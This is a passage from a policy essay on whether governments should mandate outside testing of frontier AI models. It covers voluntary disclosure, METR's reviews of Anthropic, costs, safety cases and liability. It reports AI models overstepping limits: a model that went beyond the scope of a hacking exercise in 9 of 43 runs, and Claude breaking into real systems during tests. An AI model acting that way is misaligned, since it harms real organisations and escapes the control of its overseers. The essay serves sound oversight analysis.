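Persuasion tests give a poor warning because they don't measure how many people a chatbot reaches. Only the company that runs the chatbot has the records to measure that, so requiring persuasion tests would be of little use unless auditors could also see those records.

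### Would developers do enough on their own?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that have written most about this, both say that competition makes it hard for one company to be careful alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post from 30 November in which OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposed that companies agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, but it didn't say where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough. Anthropic adds that some safeguards may be impossible for any company acting alone. It cites a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

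The voluntary record is better than these incentives would suggest. OpenAI, for example, published its early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, except where it says otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's 186-page August report includes some embarrassing admissions. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one was an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap, and because of it the company raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another admission, that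 agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

In October, Amodei argued in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies in the interest of AI safety, that Anthropic had made many sacrifices for safety, such as using strong biological filters and supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Calvin's criticisms included Anthropic's retreat from its promises to stop if it could not show that the risk was low enough, a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and a letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, attributing incidents of hacking by Claude to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill and the letter better. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still describe its own failures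 too generously.

The most telling evidence comes from outside testing. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic published its own examination of the runs in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) more than two months later.

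Preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January.

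In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated AI research was very low, but found that the company's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

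METR therefore found three times that Anthropic's reasoning was too favorable to the company, but it did not overturn Anthropic's conclusion about the risk. This supports the premise only moderately. But Anthropic invites outside reviewers, and nobody knows what they would find at a company that doesn't.

Developers also neglect some risks more than others. They test heavily for biological risks, and a biological disaster would ruin the company responsible, so its interests partly match the public's. Developers' interests conflict with the public's on persuasion, because a chatbot that is good at selling things is worth more, and they have published much less testing of it. Replication falls in between, since companies have dropped their thresholds for it but still study it and guard against it.

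Voluntary outside review might fill the gap without a law. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that since 15 October Anthropic has given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over their risk analysis. That is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to the state, and a bank can't dismiss them. Gyges is too harsh about the value of METR's work, which has found real problems, but is right that access a company can withdraw is no substitute for access that the law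 guarantees.

### Does mandatory outside testing follow?

Even if all four premises were true, a testing requirement could still do more harm than good. The most common objection is cost, but it is a weak one for the largest developers. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about 0.2% of the price of the billion-dollar supercomputers on which, according to Bengio and colleagues, companies train frontier models. A testing law that cost $1 billion a year in total would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by 1 in 10,000. But similar arithmetic can justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster, so the probability needs independent support.

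A shortage of skilled testers is a more serious problem than a shortage of money. METR needs harder test tasks than it has, and Bengio and colleagues themselves doubt that governments can quickly build the necessary expertise. If a law demanded more audits than qualified people could carry out, companies would get certificates from auditors who had barely examined their models.

The *Science* paper proposes exempting small, predictable models and low-risk academic research to limit the regulatory burden. This exemption works best for pathogen risks. It leaves a gap for persuasion, because some small models persuade about as well as large ones, and Anthropic's experiments with household devices suggest a similar gap for self-replication.

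Open-weight models also limit what regulators can achieve through testing. A regulator can require tests before a company under its authority releases weights, but it can't recall copies afterwards or compel a developer in another country. Peppin and colleagues add that thresholds based on computing power are impractical for specialised biological software, which needs much less computing power. Regulators therefore shouldn't rely on testing alone, but testing closed frontier models is still useful because it provides some warning of what freely available models may soon be able to do.

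Publishing test results for pathogens could advertise a danger, but a law can require companies to show the results to auditors without making them public. Regulators would have to check that a company asking for secrecy is protecting the public and not a commercial advantage, since Anthropic's deletions from METR's autumn assessment were openly made for commercial reasons.

The last objection is that attention to future catastrophes distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Bengio and colleagues answer that this is "not a question of either/or", because present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions. They also cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, which suggests room for more work on both. But a regulator with a small staff does have to choose. The overlap is smallest for replication, which has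 hardly harmed anyone yet, and greatest for persuasion, where an auditor who checks whether a chatbot manipulates shoppers addresses a present harm while testing for a dangerous capability.

### What could governments do instead?

A regulator could require a safety case and leave the choice of tests to the developer. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define such a case as covering a system's deployment only "in a given context". This restriction matters a great deal for persuasion because the context can include how many people use a chatbot and what they use it for, which a test of the model would not show.

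Anthropic's August report illustrates such an argument. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, several of which have supporting claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Listing the claims separately lets critics challenge a particular one and shows how quickly doubt accumulates. If an argument needed eight independent claims to be true, and each was 95% likely, it would be only about 66% likely to hold. Anthropic's argument is less fragile than that because some of its claims are fallbacks in case others fail.

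Bengio and colleagues think safety cases are politically practical, because a developer whose model has limited capabilities should find it easy to show that the model is safe. Someone who expects slow AI progress therefore has little to fear from the rule. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage safety cases and consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. OpenAI now calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The hardest claim to check is that nobody has overlooked a threat. Safety cases give testing a better structure and put the burden of proof on the developer, but they don't replace testing, because much of their evidence comes from test results.

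Liability requires less expertise from government. Bengio and colleagues would hold developers legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. On its own, that rule could reward developers for not testing for a danger, because they could then say they didn't foresee it. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by including harms that foreseeably arise from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict.

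Liability also deters too little when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. If a pandemic cost $10 trillion and the responsible company could pay at most $500 billion, it would bear only 5% of the damage and have too little reason to prevent it. Liability works even less well for persuasion, because hardly anyone could prove that a particular chatbot had changed their vote. It works better for self-replication, at least while the damage is modest and investigators can trace the first copy. Because courts can act only after the harm, liability is most useful as support for the other rules, for example by penalising a developer whose safety case turns out to be false.

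Defences outside the model work no matter which model an attacker uses, who made it or whether anyone tested it. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would also help against natural pandemics, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if AI never contributed to one. Securing ordinary computers would hinder human hackers as well as self-copying models. Peppin and colleagues' advice to study the whole chain of steps to an attack supports this approach, since a government can make any of those steps harder. The equivalent defences against persuasion are weaker, as warnings and labels have done little in experiments.

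These defences take years to build, and Bengio and colleagues expect sufficiently capable AI systems will eventually get round the ones humans design. Tests also help governments decide which defences to build first, so even a government that preferred to spend its money on vaccines and computer security would have a reason to want the results.
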